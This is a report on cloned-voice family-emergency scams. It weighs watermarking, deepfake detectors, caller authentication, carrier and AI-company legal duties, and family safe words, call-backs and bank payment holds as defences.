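C2PA, the standard with the list of 44 watermarks, works mainly by attaching a signed record to a file. The program that creates or edits a recording logs what it did, ties that record to the exact bytes of the file and signs it cryptographically. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. A valid signature proves that the signer vouched for the file, but the signer may have been mistaken or lying.

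Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that re-encoding a file, or uploading it to a platform that processes it, can strip the signed record or make it invalid. A phone call doesn't deliver a file at all. The caller's phone turns sound into a stream of compressed speech, and the listener's phone turns that back into sound. If a scammer plays a clip whose signed record marks it as synthetic, the listener hears the voice but her phone never receives the record. A voice message does arrive as a file, so a messaging app could preserve the record and display it.

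C2PA can recover lost records through what it calls a soft binding. This can be a watermark containing a key to the record, or a fingerprint, which is a summary that software computes from the sound and looks up in a registry. A fingerprint requires no change to the audio, but someone must have registered the clip beforehand. A cloning company could register everything it generates, though Kazempourradi and colleagues say a registry of millions of items can tolerate at most one mistaken match in 10 million comparisons. In their tests, watermarks and fingerprints together recovered the records of 69% of altered images. For altered audio, fingerprints recovered more records than watermarks did.

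### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is trained on many examples of real and synthetic speech, and estimates from the sound alone whether speech is synthetic. It does not require cooperation from the company that made the clone, so in principle it can detect a clone from any tool, including one that adds no watermark.

Detectors perform worse outside the laboratory. Müller and Debus trained a widely used detector on a standard research collection. Its equal error rate was 13.8% on test recordings from the same collection and 18.7% on In-the-Wild, a separate set of real and fake clips. Many published rates are lower, partly because the recordings accidentally contain clues to which clips are fake. Müller had earlier found that the length of the silence before and after the speech could predict whether a clip was fake with up to 85% accuracy. Müller and Debus removed those silences in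 their 2026 test.

Watermarks can mislead detectors in a similar way. When every fake in the training set carried a watermark and no real recording did, the detector learned to recognise the watermark and had an error rate of 0.7%. Its error rate rose to 31.2% on fakes without a watermark, and it flagged 58% of real recordings as fake after researchers watermarked them. The researchers fixed this by watermarking half of the real and half of the fake training clips. Companies that mark speech and companies that detect it would benefit from testing their products together.

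A commercial detector in the same study did much better, catching almost all of the fakes and wrongly flagging 4 of 100 genuine English clips. Adding one common watermark to the genuine clips raised the number wrongly flagged to 13. But none of these clips had been through a telephone line. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compression in real calls often suppresses the small flaws that detectors rely on.

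They also tested three detectors on two-second clips that were partly real. All three reliably rejected fully synthetic speech. When half of each clip was genuine, two accepted every clip and the third accepted 91%. A detector for family-emergency calls would have to examine short stretches separately, or it would miss a few seconds of the "daughter" among hours of the man's natural speech.

Even a very accurate detector has a problem with rare events. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 contains a fake voice, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls. Out of a million calls, 100 are fake and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 real calls, which is 9,999. The share of alerts that are right is

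95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

So about 99 in every 100 alerts would be wrong. People who get false alerts about calls from their dentist or their sister will soon ignore the alerts. Believing a false alert could be worse, because some of the flagged calls would be about a child who really is in trouble.

Checking a call in many short stretches raises the chance of a false alarm. A five-minute call contains 150 two-second stretches. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 78% of genuine calls would trigger at least one. The true figure would be lower because errors within a call tend to cluster, but a false-alarm rate measured per clip in a laboratory still can't be taken as the rate per call.

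Cutting false alarms would make a detector's alerts more reliable. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 real call in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, about half of its alerts would be right. Running the original detector only on suspicious calls, such as those from unknown numbers in which the caller asks for money, would also help. If 1 in 100 of those calls were fake, half of its alerts would be right. The same arithmetic applies to watermark detectors. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no false AudioSeal detections in 46 unmarked clips, but calculated that it would take 3,688 clips without an error to be confident that the false-detection rate was below 1 in 1,000.

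Software on the phone could also judge what the caller says. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2024) describes an Android feature, previewed by Google, that uses an AI model on the phone to listen for the patterns of known scams. It then displays a warning, for example that banks never ask customers to move money to keep it safe. This approach doesn't depend on detecting synthetic speech, because a demand for secret bail money is just as suspicious from a human impostor as from a cloned voice. But people must let software listen to their calls, and the study's participants worried about how much control they would have over it.

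### Verifying the number

Phone companies can check a call without listening to it. STIR/SHAKEN is a pair of technical standards designed to make caller-ID spoofing harder. When a call begins, the caller's phone company creates and signs a short digital statement containing the calling number, the number dialled and the time. It sends the statement with the call, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature.

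The statement includes one of three grades, known as attestation levels. An A means the phone company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. With a B, it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. A C means only that the company passed the call on from somewhere else, often abroad, and can identify the point where it entered the network. Older parts of the telephone network can't carry the statement, so some calls arrive with no grade.

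An A-level attestation under STIR/SHAKEN is good evidence that a number isn't spoofed, but it doesn't verify who is speaking. A scammer who rents a number legitimately can get an A for it. Del Mastro's caller showed a number with her area code, which he may have spoofed or bought. STIR/SHAKEN would be most useful against a scammer who spoofed the daughter's number, because the mother's phone would then show the daughter's name. Reports differ on whether that happened to Sharon Brightwell.

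The best-known experiment on how much the caller's number matters is reported in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019). The researchers placed automated scam calls to the work phones of 3,000 Arizona State University staff, who did not know about the study, and assigned 300 people to each of ten versions of the call. The message asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number, but the system recorded only whether they pressed any digit. The researchers counted someone as "possibly tricked" if they entered digits and did not later say they had seen through the call.

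| Change to the call | Possibly tricked before | Possibly tricked after |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shows a plausible office name | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Toll-free number replaces a Washington one | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Message claims to come from the university, not the tax authority | 0.5% | 6.5% |

According to the paper's summary, spoofed caller ID had a significant effect. The toll-free number produced a significant increase, but the office name did not. A difference as large as that between 7.0% and 10.3% could easily arise by chance in groups of 300. The supposed sender and the accompanying story made the most difference, raising the share thirteenfold.

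That ranking is discouraging for efforts to stop scams by authenticating numbers, since a scammer can tell a good story from any number. But the experiment used recorded messages about tax and pay, and an office name that the university's telephone office created for the study. A mother who sees "Sarah" on her screen and hears Sarah crying has much stronger reasons to believe the call, but it would be unethical to test this in an experiment.

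### Do warnings change what people do?

All of these systems eventually have to report their results to someone. Sharevski and colleagues tested spoken warnings, which a victim could hear without looking at the screen. They called 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people and played a fake scam message. Before the message, each person heard no warning, a short warning, or one that explained the scam.

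Only two of the 72 people pressed the key the message asked for, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Nobody in the group without a warning complied, so the test could not show that warnings reduce compliance, although the paper's title suggests they do. Participants liked the warnings and thought they would help.

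Reassuring labels may need even more care. Sharevski and colleagues summarise an experiment by Edwards and colleagues, who put a green "Verified Number" label under the caller's number. The label helped people decide whether to trust the call, but not work out what the caller wanted. A scammer with a legitimately rented number could benefit from such a label.

### Proving that a live person is speaking

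Since a missing watermark can't show that a voice is real, some researchers have tried to certify real speech instead. OriginStory, from a team at Arizona State University, used a microphone with extra sensors to confirm that a human being was producing the sound, then marked the recording as human at the moment of speech. In April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission named it a winner of the Voice Cloning Challenge, a competition for ways to prevent harm from cloned voices. Another winner, AI Detect, was a detector. A third, DeFake, added small distortions to people's recordings so that software would make poor clones from them, but it couldn't protect recordings that were already public.

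Hao and colleagues pursue the same goal with an ordinary smartphone. During a call, the phone emits sound at about 20 kHz, too high for most adults to hear, and records the echoes from the user's moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. Software combines this movement with the speech to produce a watermark that changes from moment to moment. The receiving phone checks that the watermark is present and that the movement fits the words, since a clip played through a loudspeaker involves no mouth movement.

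The researchers tested the system with 22 speakers and eight smartphones. On clear audio, it recognised 93% of genuine speech and accepted only 1% of replayed or synthetic speech without the ultrasound. Impostors who also supplied matching mouth movements got through in 30 to 37% of attempts.

The connection affected the system's accuracy as much as the attacker did. With G.711, a common telephone codec, the system still recognised 98% of genuine speech, although in this test it accepted 19% of the fakes even before compression. At a lower-quality setting of Opus, a codec common in internet calls, it recognised only 8% of genuine speech, so a real daughter calling her mother over a poor connection would often fail the check.

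The system also can't confirm who is speaking, because it checks that somebody's mouth is producing the speech but has no model of any particular person's mouth. A stranger using the app and sobbing in their own voice would probably pass. The family would still have to recognise the voice or verify the account behind the call.

Both people need the app, so a missing proof will mean nothing to the general public for years. A family could install it on everyone's phone in an afternoon, but scammers already have an excuse for calling without it. The caller Gary Schildhorn took for his son said that his phone had been taken, and FOX 13 reported the same excuse in Brightwell's case. A parent could conclude from the missing proof only that the call came from someone else's phone, which the caller had already said.

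## The case for legal duties on AI companies and phone carriers

Posing as a kidnapped woman's captor to take $5,400 from her parents is already a crime, so another law against it would add little. Scammers are hard to catch, especially when the money leaves the country within minutes. The companies involved are much easier to find, because the businesses that sell voice clones and the carriers that let scammers onto the phone network have offices and bank accounts. These companies earn money from services that scammers use, such as a $5 voice clone, and lose nothing when a family is robbed.

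A legal duty would make it expensive for companies to be careless. It would also protect careful companies, which now risk losing customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. A duty on companies can work even if criminals ignore the law, but several of the best-known rules apply to the caller instead.

### The robocall law

Within weeks of the fake Biden calls in January 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, issued *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The ruling, which took effect at once and remains in place, counts AI voices as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the main federal law on robocalls. Callers who use an AI voice must first get the recipient's consent, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies, and must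 say at the start who is responsible for the call. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, and state attorneys general can sue too.

The commissioners had family-emergency scams in mind, and the ruling mentions cloned voices that convince people a family member needs something from them. On its face, the ruling prohibits most cloned-voice scam calls, which were already illegal. The added prohibition helps if investigators trace a calling campaign to an American business, but does little about an unidentified caller abroad.

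Some of these calls may also fall outside the law. In its ruling, the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. That is true of a prepared clip, but in live voice conversion a person is speaking. Another passage of the ruling covers technology that makes a real person appear to be on the call, so a court could decide either way about live conversion. The law clearly does not cover an impostor who sobs into the phone without any software.

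Whether the robocall law covers a call may also depend on which voice comes first. *You Had Me at Hello–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026) describes a January 2026 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Arizona and other western states. The court held that the limits on artificial and prerecorded voices apply only when a call begins with the recording. Jennifer DeStefano's call in Arizona opened with sobbing, so it would probably still be covered. In California, Deborah Del Mastro heard a man's voice before she heard her daughter's, so under the ruling her caller may not have broken the law even if he used a clone. The FCC had taken the broader view that a call can break the law even when a live person chooses which recordings to play.

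Courts used to have to follow the FCC's view in such cases. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin v. McKesson* that they must interpret the law themselves and give the agency's interpretation only "appropriate respect", as the National Law Review's *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders* (2025) reports. Judges have already used this freedom. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit decided that the FCC had no authority to require written consent for prerecorded sales calls, as Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* reports. The Seventh Circuit decided that text messages are not "telephone calls" for one kind of private claim, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*.

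The ruling on AI voices is probably safer than either of those. Speech generated by software is "artificial" in the ordinary sense of the word, and the FCC could cite a 2023 Ninth Circuit opinion that described an artificial voice in similar terms. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), published five days after the Supreme Court's decision, argued that businesses using AI voices still needed consent. But until the appeals courts settle the question, the answer may depend on where the victim lives.

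### The disclosure proposal

In August 2024 the FCC went further and proposed that callers announce at the start of every call that they are using an AI-generated voice. In the published notice, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC also asked whether a special tone or an icon would work better. The proposal would have exempted people with speech or hearing disabilities from the robocall law's consent and identification rules when they use a synthetic voice. This would protect someone with motor neurone disease who rings home with a banked voice.

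CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, opposed the announcement, arguing that it could confuse people and discourage useful technology. Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024) also reports that Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, voted for the proposal but warned of "overdoing it early on".

Carr now chairs the FCC, but its more recent work on consent has mostly favored looser rules. A draft order from September 2026, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), would let callers interpret a request to stop calling more narrowly. Its summary includes no duty to disclose AI voices. In October the FCC was considering a petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political callers use AI voices in calls to cellphones without consent, according to ABC News'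 *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the petition as pending on 20 October. None of these steps made the 2024 proposal binding.

Families lose little without a rule requiring callers to disclose synthetic voices, because a scammer faking a kidnapping would not obey it. The rule might even help scammers if honest businesses all obeyed it, because people could come to assume that any voice without a disclosure is human.

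### What carriers must already do

The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) sets out duties for phone carriers that don't depend on the caller's honesty. The carrier where a call begins must know its customers and take effective measures to stop them making illegal calls. Every carrier must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies handing it calls don't use it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. Each carrier files a plan for preventing illegal calls in a public database, which held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026. Other carriers must not accept calls directly from a company that the FCC has removed from the database, so removal can put a company out of business.

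The Biden calls show how a phone carrier can be held to these duties. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls onto the network, agreed in August 2024 to pay the FCC $1 million. It had given the calls the highest grade of caller authentication even though the number they displayed belonged to someone else. The political consultant's $6 million fine was also for the false number rather than the cloned voice.

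The FCC wants to make phone carriers' duty to know their customers more specific. In an April 2026 news release, it said the carriers where calls originate were "in the best position" to keep scammers off the network (FCC, 2026). In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), Carr complained that some were not doing enough to vet their customers. The proposal would require carriers to collect and verify certain information before activating a customer's service, check it again if something looked suspicious, and keep it for four years after the customer left. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive KYC obligations for originating providers* (2026) puts the proposed base penalty at $2,500 per call.

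A penalty for each call affects carriers very differently depending on how many calls a scammer makes. Let *s* be the share of new customers who are scammers, *n* the number of illegal calls each one makes, and *p* the chance that the FCC penalises the carrier for any one of those calls. If a proper check would spare the carrier the penalty, then checking a new customer saves it an average of

*s* × *n* × *p* × $2,500

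Suppose that 1 new customer in 1,000 is a scammer and that the FCC penalises 1 illegal call in 1,000. If each scammer makes 10,000 automated calls, a check saves the carrier an average of $25 in penalties per new customer, which would pay for a careful look at an identity document. If each scammer is a gang that makes 40 fake kidnapping calls, the check saves only 10 cents, too little to justify checking for such gangs alone. But a carrier can't tell in advance which kind of scammer is applying, so a check it introduces because of mass robocallers would also apply to the gangs.

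A gang could still present stolen documents, but that takes more effort than typing in a false name and leaves police with a record to follow.

If the caller in Del Mastro's case rented his number from an American carrier, that carrier had a duty to know its customer. If he called from abroad and spoofed the number, responsibility would shift to the carrier that brought the call into the country. That carrier's duty is weaker here because one gang's calls hardly amount to a high volume of traffic. The FCC (2025) has asked for ideas on how to deter overseas callers from using American area codes, and in May 2026 it proposed closer checks on companies that pass calls along. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). None of these measures would apply to a call made entirely within a messaging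 app, because the carrier rules cover only services connected to the public telephone network.

The great advantage of duties on phone carriers is that they apply in the same way whether the crying on the call comes from a commercial voice-cloning service, an open-weight model or a human accomplice.

### The impersonation rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, has banned impersonation of government agencies and businesses under a rule in force since April 2024. The rule carries civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation and lets the FTC seek refunds for victims. By mid-2026 the agency had brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers (FTC, 2026).

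The FTC's rule covers impersonation of government agencies and businesses, but not of family members. In Gary Schildhorn's case, it would have covered the fake court that confirmed the bail but not the voice he took for his son's. It would not have covered Del Mastro's call at all, since a drug cartel presumably doesn't count as a business under the rule.

When the FTC completed the rule, it proposed two additions. One would forbid impersonating individuals. The other, which could apply directly to voice-cloning companies, would forbid supplying goods or services to someone the supplier knows, or has reason to know, will use them for illegal impersonation. More than two years later, the FTC still described the rule as one about government agencies and businesses.

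A rule against impersonating individuals would make it easier for the FTC to recover victims' money, provided it could find whoever had it. The FTC can already treat a cloned-voice scam as deceptive, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision ended its use of the legal power behind most of its refunds. It now depends mainly on a narrower power that requires the breach of a specific rule, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025).

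The same report describes cases against companies that helped scammers without running a scam themselves. Walmart paid $10 million to settle charges over its money-transfer service. The FTC alleged that the company knew scammers were persuading people to send money from its stores but kept processing the transfers without properly training staff or warning customers. The payment processor Paddle paid $5 million over its work for fake technical-support schemes.

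Walmart's settlement forbids it to send or pay out a transfer that it knows, or "consciously avoids knowing", results from fraud. A similar standard would suit voice cloning. A company that had received police reports about voices cloned with its software, and still accepted a ticked box as proof of consent, would struggle to claim ignorance. A student who published a general-purpose speech model would face much less legal risk. This partly answers the objection that liability would crush small developers, although even one with a good defence may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

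### Suing a voice-cloning company

Some people have already sued over copies of their voices. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a 2024 New York case, two voice actors alleged that Lovo had sold clones of their voices made from recordings they had supplied for other purposes. In July 2025 the judge dismissed much of the case but allowed claims under New York's civil-rights and consumer-protection laws to continue. Two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in 2024 and later settled. Lovo and ElevenLabs were among the six companies that Consumer Reports tested.

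A parent who lost money to a scammer would have a harder case than the actors, who could point to a voice that Lovo was selling. Del Mastro would first have to show that her caller used a clone, which she might not be able to do with no recording of the call. She would then have to find out which company made the clone and prove that the company should have refused. The company would reply that a criminal caused her loss.

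A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by examining a company's safeguards without linking them to a particular call. The Consumer Federation of America's draft complaint against Speechify does this with results from product tests. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Unless the bill also helped victims identify the tool used, families would still have trouble suing a voice-cloning company under it.

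### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides the duties between the company that provides an AI system and whoever uses it. The provider of a system that generates speech must mark its output in a form that software can detect. If a system talks to people, its provider must make sure they know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. Someone who uses AI to make a deepfake, meaning a convincing imitation of a real person or event, must disclose that it is artificial. This duty is lighter for plainly artistic or satirical work.

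The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a grace period of several months for marking, but only for systems already on the market by that August. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

If a scammer called someone in Europe using a relative's cloned voice, he would ignore his duty under Article 50 of the EU AI Act to disclose the fake. The cloning company would still have to mark the speech as artificial. But Article 50 doesn't require the victim's carrier or phone maker to check for the mark, so the victim might never be warned. A further rule could require this check once watermarks survive phone calls well enough to justify it.

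The EU AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its requirements, but not from Article 50. A developer who offers an open-weight speech system in the EU must therefore build in a mark that identifies its audio as AI-generated. Regulators can fine a foreign developer that has business or assets in Europe, but they can't stop a scammer from switching off the marking code. Fines are also unlikely to deter an anonymous developer with no assets.

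### State laws and federal bills

American states have taken several approaches. Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives people rights over their voices and also covers those who supply tools for copying them. California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the European marking rule. Pennsylvania has made deepfake fraud a separate crime.

| State law | Whom it binds | Penalty | Status | A cloned relative's call |
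|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | People who use a voice without permission in certain ways, and suppliers of tools made mainly for unauthorised copying | Damages and court orders; some uses are a crime | In force since July 2024 | Could reach the supplier of a tool made for this purpose |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users | $5,000 per violation per day | Start date of 2 August 2026 | Would require a hidden mark if the clone came from a large company |
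| Pennsylvania, Act 35 of 2025 | Anyone who makes or spreads a deepfake in order to defraud | Up to seven years in prison | In force since September 2025 | Covers the scammer |

Most speech systems have many honest uses, so Tennessee's test would cover few suppliers. California's threshold spares small developers the cost of compliance, but scammers can use those developers' products. Pennsylvania's law gives prosecutors another charge to bring, but only if police catch the scammer.

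Federal policy may also override some of these laws. In December 2025, Carr announced that the FCC would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would replace conflicting state rules (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). A single standard would be easier for a small company to follow than fifty different ones, but it could leave people with less protection than their state had given them.

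The NO FAKES Act, the federal bill on voices that has advanced furthest, would give every American a right over digital copies of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026. The vote was unanimous, and the bill then went to the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, said that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

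Despite Blackburn's argument, the bill is poorly suited to scam calls. Its main requirement for companies is that online platforms remove unauthorised replicas, and a phone call leaves nothing online to remove. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints. To avoid that liability, a cautious platform might delete lawful parody, so the bill could restrict some legitimate speech while doing little for parents like Del Mastro.

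Other bills would increase the punishment for fraud that involves AI. The bipartisan AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in the House in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties. But police already struggle to catch the offenders who would face these heavier sentences. *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026) reports that a national anti-scam strategy was also proposed at the July 2026 Senate hearing where Del Mastro testified. Such a strategy might help more if it made one agency responsible for combining what carriers, voice-cloning companies and police know about a scam, since each has only part of the information.

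## The case for family checks and payment delays

Cloning companies, phone makers and carriers can stop a scam only if they recognise an impostor, a synthetic voice or a false number. A fourth view holds that protection should depend little on such detection. Scammers were posing as grandchildren to take grandparents' savings long before software could copy a voice, so a good defence should work whatever the caller sounds like. On this view, the bank should hold the payment until the family has found out where the relative is.

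### A $21 million scam without a known clone

In February 2025 a federal grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians over a grandparent scam that took more than $21 million between summer 2021 and June 2024. According to prosecutors in the IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025), callers near Montreal posed as a grandchild who needed bail after a car crash, then others posed as the grandchild's lawyer. The "lawyer" often told victims that a gag order prevented them from telling anyone. Someone posing as a bail bondsman then came to the house for the cash. Some victims got another call saying the bail had gone up, according to Michigan Public's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* (2025).

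There were hundreds of victims, according to the indictment. Even if there were 999, the average loss would be about $21,000, roughly four times what Deborah Del Mastro and her husband sent.

Prosecutors don't appear to have alleged any use of AI. Their 2025 announcement doesn't mention it, and neither do two later ones from the IRS, *Canadian man detained in connection with "grandparent scam" indictment* (2026) and *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (2026). Michigan Public's account of the indictment mentions voice cloning only as something other scammers do.

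The callers' records also suggest that they relied on volume. Donoghue reports in *Grandparent scam arraignment for first defendant* that police seized hundreds of call lists, and that one sheet gave the names, addresses, ages, phone numbers and estimated incomes of 34 people in Vermont. To clone a voice, the callers would also have needed to identify each person's grandchild and find a recording. Instead, they used a script that they had refined over time.

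Other groups worked similarly. The U.S. Secret Service (2025) describes one that took over $3 million from hundreds of people between August 2020 and May 2021 and used couriers to collect the cash. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that call-centre employees kept a running scoreboard of which callers had brought in the money.

Punishment comes slowly. Jimmy Ylimaki, who prosecutors said posed as the lawyer in the Montreal scheme, fled to Nicaragua. He pleaded guilty only in October 2026 (Lapierre, 2026, *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty*), more than two years after the raids.

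These cases show that the scam can succeed without a clone, but a clone could make it more convincing. The 911 dispatcher's warning didn't persuade Jennifer DeStefano, because the crying sounded exactly like her daughter's. Phoning the daughter works equally well whether the sobbing voice is a clone or a stranger's, but a parent who is certain the voice is their child's may see no reason to phone.

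### Calling the relative back

To make a call-back, the person ends the call and dials the relative's number from their own contacts, not the number on the screen or one the caller supplies. Calling a number the scammer controls can seem to confirm the story, as it did when Gary Schildhorn rang a supposed court about his son's bail. Caller-ID spoofing doesn't defeat a call-back, because it changes what the victim's screen displays, not where an outgoing call goes.

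If the relative answers a call and is safe at work, the story is false, and few other checks are as conclusive. A Connecticut woman avoided losing $25,000 this way in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* (2026). Schildhorn, DeStefano and Del Mastro also learned the truth by speaking to their children, though Del Mastro only after paying.

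The relative may not answer. They could be asleep, in a meeting or on a plane, and scammers often explain the silence in advance by saying that someone has taken the phone. A frightened parent could easily treat an unanswered call as proof, but it is weak evidence. Suppose a daughter answers 60% of her mother's calls on an ordinary day and 10% in a real emergency. The odds that the emergency is real then rise by a factor of

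P(no answer | real) / P(no answer | scam) = 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25

If 1 in 1,000 secret demands for bail or ransom were genuine, an unanswered call would raise that only to about 1 in 445.

Families can prepare by listing other people who would know where the relative is, such as a partner, a flatmate or the front desk at work. If three of them each answer 60% of the time, independently, the chance of reaching none is 0.4³, or about 6%. The list should be on paper as well as in the phone, because the phone may be in use.

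Checking is harder when the caller forbids hanging up. A fake lawyer's gag order is fairly easy to defy, and Montreal's police advise people to phone a relative or the police even if the caller has told them not to (SPVM's *Grandparents Fraud*). But defying a man who threatens to kill your daughter feels like risking her life, so families need a way to check while the line stays open. The person on the call can silently send a text message or pass a note asking a spouse or a shop assistant to phone the relative. Someone else made the decisive call for DeStefano. A family can agree beforehand that whoever sees such a note will phone the relative before asking questions.

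### Using a safe word

A safe word is useful when a call-back fails, and it can also help a relative who really is in trouble. Someone calling from a police station on a borrowed phone can give the word to identify themselves even if they can't answer their own phone.

The family chooses the code word together, preferably in person. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, advises against common words, birthdays and pet names. It recommends practising the code word and using different ones with different groups. A scammer may be able to find a pet's name on Instagram, but has only a 1-in-2,000 chance of guessing a word picked at random from a list of 2,000 on the first try. During a call, the parent asks for the word without giving a hint and accepts nothing else, whatever excuse the caller gives.

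A correct answer proves that the speaker knows the secret word, but not that they are free or that the story is true. A grandson with a gambling debt, for example, could give the right word and lie about why he needs money. A wrong answer is less conclusive, because a real daughter who has just crashed her car may forget a word she last used two years ago. The family can then ask about something they have never posted online, and try the call-back as well.

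In the calls described so far, scammers could easily have avoided a request for a safe word, because the "relative" spoke only briefly before someone else took over. A safe word can protect against a prepared clip only if the parent gets to ask for it, so the family should agree that nobody pays until someone has given the word, even if the caller says "she can't come to the phone."

A scammer could also learn the word by calling the daughter first, pretending to be her father and saying he has forgotten it, or by finding it in a hacked family chat. Families should avoid writing the word in messages and should replace it after using it on a call, in case a scammer heard it.

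Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor at the University of Cincinnati who studies how voices persuade people, told Arshad that families need a code word. The advice is sensible, but no trial seems to have measured whether people remember to ask for the code word under pressure, and it isn't clear how many families have one. General knowledge about scams may not be enough. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* reports that awareness of common tactics is improving, but many adults still take risks.

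Researchers could run a trial without faking a kidnapping by making practice calls about a mild problem, such as a lost wallet. They could ask volunteer families to expect a call within the next six months, and randomly assign them to choose a safe word, practise calling back, or receive only a leaflet. The trial would show how many people remember the check months later, though probably not how many would manage it while terrified.

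### Stopping the payment

A bank clerk who hasn't heard the caller crying can judge the payment more calmly than the parent can. How much anyone can do depends on the payment method.

| Payment | Who could intervene | Why the money is hard to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The sending or receiving bank | Criminals quickly move it to other accounts |
| Wire for cash pickup | Counter staff or the transfer company | Someone may collect it within minutes |
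| Cash courier | The bank where the victim withdraws the cash | The courier leaves with it |
| Gift cards | The shop's cashier | The scammer needs only the numbers on the cards |
| Cryptocurrency machine | The machine's operator | No bank can reverse the transfer |

The simplest measure is for staff to ask questions. A victim who believes they are under a gag order has a reason to lie about what the money is for, so "Is this for a family member?" may get a false answer. Staff would do better to ask whether anyone has told the customer to keep the payment secret, and to offer to phone the relative from the back office. Walmart has a related duty under its settlement with the FTC, which allows it to offer money transfers only if it takes timely action to deter and prevent those induced by fraud.

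Since October 2024, UK rules have also allowed banks to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Some firms, including American brokerages, ask customers to name a trusted contact whom staff can ring if they suspect exploitation. For a family-emergency scam, the contact should be someone likely to know where the children and grandchildren are. Customers should be free not to name one, because relatives sometimes steal from older people too.

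A payment hold helps if it allows time for someone outside the caller's control to reach the relative. Time alone doesn't expose the scam. Del Mastro was on the phone for hours, but the caller kept her too busy to check the story.

### Making banks pay

The UK has given banks a financial reason to intervene. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into making a transfer. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Reimbursement is capped at £85,000 per claim, and the firm may deduct up to £100. A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, as Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) explains, but being deceived does not in itself count as gross negligence.

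The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, counted ineligible cases too and found that the share reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. Results ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they recorded their cases differently.

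The rule may also have prevented fraud. The monthly value of APP scams over the UK's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, equivalent to a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

Frontier Economics couldn't compare these results with a control group because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence is that the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. The first group had the most to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own.

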